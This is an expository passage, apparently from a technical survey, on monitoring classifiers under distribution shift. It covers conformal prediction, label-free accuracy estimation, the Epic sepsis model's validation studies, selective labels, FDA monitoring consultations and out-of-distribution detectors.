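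Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, reaches the same conclusion for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A single temperature, chosen using the true labels, restored calibration on all five real graphs tested. Bahi then replaced the labels with an estimate of accuracy from unlabelled data. This halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on the real graphs.

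Most photographs that differ from the training set differ in more complicated ways than added blur. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a need for closer study of these natural shifts, and tests five calibration methods used during training in combination with ten used afterwards. The tests include classifiers built on foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data.

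Garg and colleagues measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy on new images. ECE can't be smaller than this gap. For an ImageNet network under natural shifts, such as a fresh collection of photographs, temperature scaling reduced the average gap from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points. They also used the Living-17 data set to test networks on subgroups that were missing from training, as when a network that learned "dog" from some breeds is shown others. There, temperature scaling reduced the gap only from 35.7 to 26.1 points.

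### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single confidence score, and guarantees that the set contains the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The network doesn't have to be calibrated. An engineer takes labelled images not used in training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true class. With 99 images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

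Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new image then includes every class whose probability is at least 0.15. If the network gives "cat" 0.70, "dog" 0.20 and "fox" 0.10, the set contains "cat" and "dog".

For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, in the sorted list. The proof of the guarantee only involves counting. Add the new image's true score, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 known ones. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, and the set then contains the true class. Hence

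$$P(\text{true class is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so the guarantee also holds for a poor network, though its sets will be larger. The guarantee is an average over all images. If one image in five is hard, the sets could contain the right class for 98% of the easy images and only 58% of the hard ones, for an average of 90%.

A blurred image is not exchangeable with 99 clean ones, because the classifier tends to give its true class a lower probability. If that probability is below 0.15 for 30% of blurred images, the sets leave out the true class 30% of the time instead of 10%. The sets may grow a little, but not necessarily enough. An engineer who knows how much more or less common each kind of image has become can correct for this by reweighting the scores, as long as the relationship between images and labels hasn't changed.

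Other versions of the method adjust the tolerance as they go. A simple rule starts with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and updates it after every image:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 if it didn't. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the tolerance by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The updates cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss. Adding them up over $N$ images gives

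$$\text{misses} = 0.1\,N + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma}.$$

When the tolerance is zero or lower, the set contains every class and can't miss, so the tolerance never falls below −0.009. The last term is therefore at most 10.9, and 10,000 images can produce at most 1,010 misses, however the pictures change. Many of those misses may still cluster just after a sudden change.

Like the forecaster with running surpluses in the previous section, this rule works for any sequence of events because it uses every outcome. Computing each $\text{err}_t$ requires a label, so if the annotators stop work on the day the camera lens gets dirty, the tolerance stops adjusting and the guarantee no longer holds.

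### Estimating accuracy from confidence

One accuracy figure for the new images would be enough to choose a new temperature. Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues mentioned earlier, estimates that figure without labels for the new images. If the network is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled images of the old kind, the engineer sets a threshold so that 100 of them have a lower confidence. If 250 of 1,000 new images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

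The method assumes that the number of images below the threshold still matches the number of errors, although the images below the threshold needn't be the misclassified ones. With temperature scaling and the better overall of two confidence measures, the average error of the estimates ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points on the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks, and from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four data sets with subgroups missing from training.

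Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the assumption holds exactly, and identify a change that makes it fail. In a numerical version of that model, a classifier separates cows from camels using shape and background. The shape always points to the right animal, with a strength $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The background adds 0.4 in favour of the animal usually found there. When the background matches the animal, the total is $x + 0.4$ and the answer is right. When it doesn't match, as with a cow on sand, the total is $x - 0.4$, and the answer is wrong if $x$ is below 0.4. Confidence depends on the absolute value of the total.

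The classifier mislabels 40% of the mismatched photographs. The 40% with $x$ between 0.2 and 0.6 have a total with an absolute value below 0.2, and no matched photograph does. The number of photographs below this threshold therefore equals the number of errors, although half of those photographs are classified correctly. This estimate remains correct when mismatched photographs become more common, but it fails when fog weakens the shapes.

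| Photographs | Mismatched | Range of $x$ | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set | 20% | 0 to 1 | 92% | 92% |
| More cows on sand | 50% | 0 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| The same in light fog | 50% | 0 to 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| The same in thick fog | 50% | 0 to 0.2 | 50% | 100% |

In thick fog the classifier follows the background every time, and its wrong answers all have enough confidence to clear the threshold.

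### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Several networks provide information that a single one can't. Earlier work had found that, on many benchmarks, plotting the accuracy of networks trained on the same task on new images against their accuracy on old images gives points close to a line. Finding that line requires labels for the new images. Building on this result, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted how often pairs of networks give the same answer on old and new images, which requires no labels. Those points also lay close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, whenever the accuracies did.

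An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert old accuracy into new accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, which brings the points closer to a straight line. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement rates gave a line with slope $a = 0.857$ and intercept $b = -0.205$. A network with 95% accuracy on the original test set has a position of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

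In place of labels, the method assumes that a shift changes agreement between networks in the same way as it changes accuracy. Nobody has fully explained why it should. The assumption holds for neural networks but not for the other kinds of classifier that Baek and colleagues tried, such as random forests. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the method, along with their results for thresholded confidence.

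| New images | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 (new collection) | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Baek and colleagues report an error of 2 points or less where the linear trend holds, but their own figure for CIFAR-10.2 is nearly twice that. When the agreement rates are widely scattered around the line, as they were on the tissue and wildlife images, an engineer has reason to distrust the estimate before seeing any labels. The method needs a collection of networks, though saved copies from different stages of a single training run can serve. With those, the error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

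The warning sign can also fail. Suppose a set of networks sorts photographs of leaves into healthy, fungal and bacterial. In a new region, a bacterium causes the spots that a fungus causes at home, but the photographs look the same. Each pair of networks agrees as often as before, so the points lie on a perfect line. The method therefore predicts 90% accuracy for a network that was right 90% of the time at home. If 30% of the photographs show these spots, and the network used to be right about nine in ten of them, its accuracy is now between 63% and 66%.

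### Why no method works for every shift

Thresholded confidence would also predict 90% for the leaves, as would any other method that relies on the old labels and the new photographs. This is the two-worlds argument again, and a short proof extends it to Garg and colleagues' general result.

Suppose two different accounts of how labels depend on the new images, $q_1$ and $q_2$, are both consistent with everything known. A classifier could give each image the class whose probability under $q_1$ exceeds its probability under $q_2$ by the most. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so at least one class is more probable under $q_1$ wherever the accounts differ. This classifier is therefore more accurate if $q_1$ is true than if $q_2$ is, and no single estimate of its accuracy can be right in both cases.

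An assumption can guarantee a correct accuracy estimate for every classifier only if it leaves one possible set of class probabilities for each image. Anyone who knows those probabilities can pick the most probable class for each image. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

The argument doesn't rule out good estimates for common shifts. A plant pathologist might know that no such bacterium lives in the new region. An engineer who knows that the only change is a certain kind of blur can blur the old labelled images and measure the accuracy directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related method, which simulates possible shifts at design time and trains a second model to predict their effect on performance. It notes that estimation methods commonly assume that labels still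 depend on inputs in the same way, and that researchers have mostly studied one source of change at a time, although population changes and data faults can occur together.

Recent papers have looked for better evidence of a network's performance than the network itself can provide. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift biases the network's predictions, and therefore any estimate based on them, so it adds a foundation model as a second source. This could help with the cows in fog if the foundation model recognises them better, but it would not help with the leaves, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two causes.

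Ranking classifiers may be easier than estimating their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared agreement with true accuracy on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects and on the RxRx1 cell images. Calibration failed on both, but the rank correlations were still 0.926 and 0.979. Rankings can also fail. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested label-free ways to choose among pretrained models for classifying white blood cells. One score, which favours models whose predictions are spread widely over the cell types, picked the best model when all types were equally common but consistently failed when some were much more common than others.

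### Detecting a change and measuring the harm

Tests can detect a change in the pictures without labels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to test whether two batches of images come from the same distribution. For each class, the best method overall takes the probabilities that the classifier gives to old images and to new ones, and finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With ten classes there are ten comparisons, so a test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm only if at least one of them has a p-value below 0.5%.

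Across many simulated shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this test detected 47% of shifts when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000. It detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do the same for small ones. A larger sample makes a test more sensitive to any difference, including those that don't affect accuracy.

Two of the detected shifts were harmless. In one, the classifier trained on photographs of objects taken from one half of a full circle of angles, then received photographs from the other half. The test correctly detected a change, but accuracy didn't fall. The other was in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value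 of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The leaves are the opposite case, since their photographs haven't changed and the test would detect no shift while accuracy fell by about a quarter.

Rabanser and colleagues use a few labels to judge whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then ask an annotator to label the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, they treat the shift as harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the new images. However, the selected images are the most unusual ones, so the original classifier may do worse on them than on a random sample of the new images.

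## Hospital sepsis alarms, whose outcomes are late, disputed and altered by treatment

A hospital alarm can change what happens to the patient, and staff may then never learn what would have happened without it. An image classifier's answer doesn't change what a photograph shows, so an annotator can still label the photograph years later.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive.

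Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' patient-record software. The first version computes a weighted sum of items in the patient's record and converts it into a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

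### Tests of the first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with outcomes for 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. The researchers also plotted predicted against observed risk and judged the calibration poor.

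The score reached 6, triggering an alert, in 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 of these (about 12%) were sepsis cases. The other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total, never triggered an alert. An alarm is most useful when doctors haven't yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who examined a patient each time the score exceeded 6 would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at Michigan's setting, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

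Kamran and colleagues then asked whether the model detected sepsis before doctors suspected it. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that tissues lack oxygen). Such an order suggests that someone already suspects sepsis. The table shows how the model performed as they removed its later scores.

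| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so a model given the orders can "predict" sepsis from what staff have already done, a problem researchers call label leakage. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

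The comparison may exaggerate the drop. A patient's record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score in the period examined. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the others stayed for 86 hours or more. The longer stays gave patients without sepsis many more chances to reach a high score, which may be why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

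Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published positive results. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

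### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the study counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

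Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also concluded that the new version maintains its performance before doctors act. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That order matters because Kamran and colleagues found that lactate was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of cases.

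Better ranking has not removed the false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

The new version has one explicit competence limit. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, because they are unreliable without one. This is a check on operating conditions, like the monitor Dario and colleagues describe for weather and position during a landing. It requires no labels, but its drawback is that between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria before the model had a usable score.

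### Three definitions of sepsis

All of these results depend on what counts as sepsis. No single test establishes whether a patient has it, so researchers apply rules to the patient's record. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, requires signs of organ damage, a culture and antibiotics. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires organ damage and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance, requires organ damage, a culture and sustained antibiotic treatment.

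Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same scores from the new version.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but it ranks patients best when sepsis is defined by SEP-1, and its calibration is worst under that same definition. To measure calibration, the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, although they warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

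The three errors would be consistent with rescaled scores that averaged about 0.08 and were too high at every level. The error under each definition would then be 0.08 minus the share of visits with sepsis, which gives 0.051, 0.068 and 0.060 and matches the table after rounding. These errors are large given how rare sepsis is. A useless model that gave every patient a score of zero would have errors of only 0.029, 0.012 and 0.020.

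Recalibration can correct the scores for only one definition of sepsis at a time. If an engineer lowered their average to 0.029 to match the Sepsis-3 rate, they would still be about two and a half times too high on average for SEP-1. Data from more patients would not show which version of the scores is right, because the scores are meant to predict a different outcome under each definition.

Epic and its critics in Michigan had a dispute of this kind. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

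The definitions also set when sepsis begins, and doctors may want to treat sooner. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. The typical warning in the study by Dutta and colleagues came 3.4 hours before onset, which would count as early by the label but might come hours after a doctor would have wanted to treat. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

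### Labels that wait for discharge

A hospital that relies on billing codes gets its labels after the patient leaves. Among the sepsis patients studied by Kamran and colleagues, half stayed for more than 225 hours, or about nine days, after meeting the criteria. At one score every 20 minutes, the model would produce about 675 more scores for a patient who stayed 225 hours before the label arrived.

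The wait also skews the labels available so far, because patients without sepsis leave sooner. Suppose 1,000 patients are admitted on the same day and 49 develop sepsis. Based on the lengths of stay in the study, more than half of the 951 patients without sepsis would have left within five days, but fewer than a quarter of the 49 with it. The completed records would contain at most 12 sepsis cases among nearly 490 patients, or about 2.5%. A model that correctly predicted 4.9% would appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until every patient in the group has left.

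Because sepsis is rare, the hospital must also wait for enough cases. Suppose it admits 100 patients a day and 3 of them develop sepsis. If the model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital needs about 92 cases, by the standard formula, to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Collecting them would take about a month, plus the wait for discharge, and a fault that began on the first day would affect alarms throughout.

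### When an alarm prevents what it predicts

When an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the positive label that would have confirmed the prediction is never recorded. Suppose a model's confidence matches how often patients would develop sepsis if there were no alarm. It gives 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.30, and 300 of them would develop sepsis without an alarm. It gives another 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.10, and 100 of them would. The hospital sets the alert threshold at 0.20, so doctors receive alarms only for the first group and treat those patients early. The table shows what an auditor would find afterwards.

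| Share of cases the alarm prevents | Sepsis at 0.30 | Sepsis at 0.10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Half | 15% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Four fifths | 6% | 10% | 0.43 |

The model looks worse as the alarm prevents more cases of sepsis. In the last row, the alarm has prevented 240 cases, yet the auditor finds that the model ranks patients worse than guessing would.

Recalibrating the model on these outcomes would be harmful. If the alarm prevents half the cases, an engineer sees sepsis in 15% of the first group and lowers the confidence from 0.30 to 0.15. That is below the alarm threshold of 0.20, so the alarms stop and the sepsis rate returns to 30%. No confidence is correct for these patients, because any value of 0.20 or more leads to a rate of 15% and any lower value leads to a rate of 30%.

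Outcomes also depended on the forecasts in Oakes's invented climate. Randomising the forecasts, as Foster and Vohra did, doesn't solve the problem here, because hospital staff see the forecast before they act.

Alarms can also make a model look better than it is. A patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They suggest that the effect was small, since the hospitals already had alarms from the first version and sepsis rates didn't change after the switch. But the rates would also stay the same if alarms prevented some cases and caused a similar number of other patients to be labelled as having sepsis.

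Part of the solution is to state whether the confidence refers to patients who get an alarm or to those who don't. A hospital can measure the risk without alarms by running the model silently before launch, as Dutta and colleagues did. Doctors still treat patients they suspect have sepsis, so this measures the risk under ordinary care, not without treatment.

Once the alarms are in use, measuring that risk requires withholding some at random. Suppose the hospital withholds them from 100 of the 1,000 patients given a confidence of 0.30. About 30 will develop sepsis, giving an estimate of 30% with a margin of 9 points. If an alarm prevents half of all cases, about 15 of those 30 people develop sepsis because their alarms were withheld. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

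Calibration can't show whether an alarm saves lives, and death rates can mislead too. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that reported better outcomes after the Epic model was introduced, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower. They caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also record 50 patients with mild cases who all survive, the rate falls to 13%, even though the same number of patients died.

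### Patients nobody tests

If doctors don't suspect sepsis in a patient who has it, they may never take a culture, and under Sepsis-3 the patient is then recorded as a negative. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that their analysis left out any sepsis cases that never led to cultures and antibiotics.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem in a study of bail decisions. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. The court learns whether released defendants return, but nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the data, so a released and a detained defendant with identical records may pose different risks. Training or testing a model only on released defendants ignores that difference.

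The doctor's decision to order a test plays the same role in a hospital. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.30. Doctors test 600 of them, and 20% of the tests, or 120, are positive. Assume that the test is always right. The other 400 patients could include no cases or 400 cases, so the total is between 120 and 520, and the true rate is anywhere from 12% to 52%. In general, if doctors test a share $t$ of patients and a share $r$ of the tests is positive,

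$$t\,r \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; t\,r + (1-t).$$

The width of this range is $1-t$, the untested share. With ten times as many patients and the same share tested, it would still be 40 points wide. The confidence of 0.30 lies inside the range, so these data can't show that it is wrong. An analyst who counted every untested patient as healthy would report a sepsis rate of 12%, and one who dropped the untested patients would report 20%. Both would call the model overconfident, but it would be perfectly calibrated if 180 of the 400 untested patients (45%) had sepsis.

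That may seem unlikely, since doctors tend to test the patients who look sickest. If the untested patients are no more likely to have sepsis than the tested ones, at most 80 of them have it, and the range shrinks to between 12% and 20%. The model would then be overconfident. But this assumption is least safe for patients with unusual symptoms, because doctors can mistake their sepsis for something else. An alarm would also be most valuable for these patients.

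Random testing replaces the assumption with labels. If the hospital tests 100 of the 400 untested patients at random and 10 have sepsis, the estimate for all 400 is 40 cases, with a margin of about 24. Adding the 120 known cases gives a true rate of 16%, with a margin of 2.4 points. This requires taking blood from 100 people whose doctors saw no need for it. Some samples will be contaminated with skin bacteria, which can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The equivalent for bail would be to release a random sample of the people a judge wanted to detain, which few courts would accept.

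Comparing doctors who test at different rates can provide some of the same information without an experiment. Suppose a second doctor sees similar patients, also assigned a confidence of 0.30, but tests 90% of them, and 16% of the tests are positive. The true rate among these patients is between 14.4% and 24.4%. If both doctors' patients have the same underlying risk, that range also applies to the first doctor's patients and rules out a true rate of 30%.

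This comparison requires no extra tests, but it works only if patients are assigned to doctors at random. If the thorough doctor works nights and sicker people arrive at night, the two doctors' patients aren't comparable. Some uncertainty also remains unless one doctor tests nearly everyone.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency in a method they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of a similar 1,000. The researchers let the model select 200 more people to detain, the ones it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known, so the researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the 700 whom the strict judge released. The comparison shows whether the model would choose better than the strict judge, but it doesn't reveal the risk of the 100 people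 whom the lenient judge detained.

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels, such as those used for image classifiers, can't fill these gaps by themselves, because the hospital's records could be the same whether none or 180 of the 400 untested patients had sepsis.

### What regulators ask about monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has begun asking how to measure the accuracy of AI devices in use. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), it said that developers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave as clinical conditions change. It requested comments by 1 December 2025 and stressed that the document was not guidance.

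The agency asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, where their data come from and what triggers a closer look at a device. It also asked how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and how they detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. Input monitoring doesn't require outcome data, but it would miss most of the problems described here. For instance, an alarm that prevents sepsis changes the labels without making the next patient's record look unusual.

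Two of the questions are related to these problems. One is about how organisations deal with incomplete data, and the other is about how users' behaviour affects performance over time. No question specifically covers how to evaluate a device whose advice changes the outcome, or how to count patients who never had a test.

In August 2026 the FDA followed with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that produce text or other open-ended output. According to the FDA's announcement (2026), the paper describes a competency assessment loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and examined, followed by monitoring proportionate to risk. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation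 model as well as their own device. The paper is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and, like the earlier request, sets no requirements.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but for a device like a sepsis alarm, it would postpone part of the evaluation until the device is already influencing treatment. A silent trial is easiest to run before launch, when no one yet depends on the alarms.

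*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 1 October 2026, include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. That guidance has been in draft since January 2025. The priorities also include a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

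## Image classifiers shown objects of new kinds

An image classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no right answer to give when shown an aeroplane. This differs from diagnosing sepsis, where one of a model's two possible answers is right even if nobody ever finds out which. Recalibrating the image classifier can't help, because its accuracy on aeroplanes is zero at every level of confidence. A detector that flags the photograph as showing neither a cat nor a dog might help.

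Researchers have proposed dozens of these detectors over the past decade. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which provides a common test for them, covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet alone.

### Scores from a trained network

Most detectors leave the network as it is and compute one score per image, high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. An engineer chooses a threshold, and the system flags every image whose score is below it. The usual baseline score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence at a temperature of 1.

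Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The energy score also responds to their size. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, then

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 9 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", and gives a photograph of an aeroplane logits of 4 and 1. Its confidence is 0.95 for both, but their energy scores are 9.05 and 4.05. The energy score detects unfamiliar images to the extent that they produce smaller logits, which ordinary training does not ensure.

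Other detectors use the features $h(x)$, which are the numbers that the network's last hidden layer passes to its final layer. The Mahalanobis detector averages the features of the training images in each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, then measures how far a new image lies from the nearest centre:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary, and vary together, within a class. Its inverse puts the distance in units of the usual spread, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that hardly varies. A nearest-neighbour detector does without centres and uses the distance to the closest training image $x_i$:

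$$s_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = -\min_i \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert.$$

A cat-and-dog network with only two features shows how two of these scores can disagree. The first feature separates cats from dogs, and the second measures how many long straight edges the picture contains. Cats average 4 on the first feature and dogs average −4, while both average 2 on the second. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The final layer ignores the second feature and sets the difference between the logits to two thirds of the first.

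Suppose an aeroplane has features of 4.5 and 7. The logit difference is 3, so the network classifies it as a cat with a confidence of 0.95. About 95% of real cats and dogs get a confidence above 0.83, and a detector that uses this value as its threshold accepts the aeroplane as familiar. The aeroplane's squared distance from the centre of the cats is $0.5^2 + 5^2 = 25.25$. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of cats lie within a squared distance of 5.99, so the Mahalanobis detector flags the aeroplane as unfamiliar.

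Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The engineer collects images that belong to none of the $K$ classes and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr)}_{\text{give the right class}} + \;\alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x'), u\bigr)}_{\text{favour no class}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability $1/K$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The engineer hopes the trained network will also spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown new kinds of objects that weren't in the collection.

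### Near and far

Papers on these detectors usually report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. The name is confusing because a "positive" here is a familiar image. The researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and FPR@95 is the share of new images that also pass. A lower FPR@95 is better, and random scores would give 95%.

The result depends heavily on what the new images show. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of the benchmark above, divides sets of new images into near and far. Near sets differ from the training data only in the kinds of object shown, while far sets also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are a near set.

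*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large ImageNet classifier. The table gives the result of the best detector for each set of new images.

| New images | Type | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO (new classes, each image checked by hand) | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
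| ImageNet-OOD (new classes from a larger ImageNet) | near | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB hard (similar classes from a larger ImageNet) | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best of 21 detectors for each set requires knowing which images are new. The objects in ImageNet-OOD also weren't really new to EVA02-L. Their images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection whose labels the network learned before its final training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The texture set has an error in the other direction, because some of its pictures show ImageNet objects and correctly accepting them counts as a mistake.

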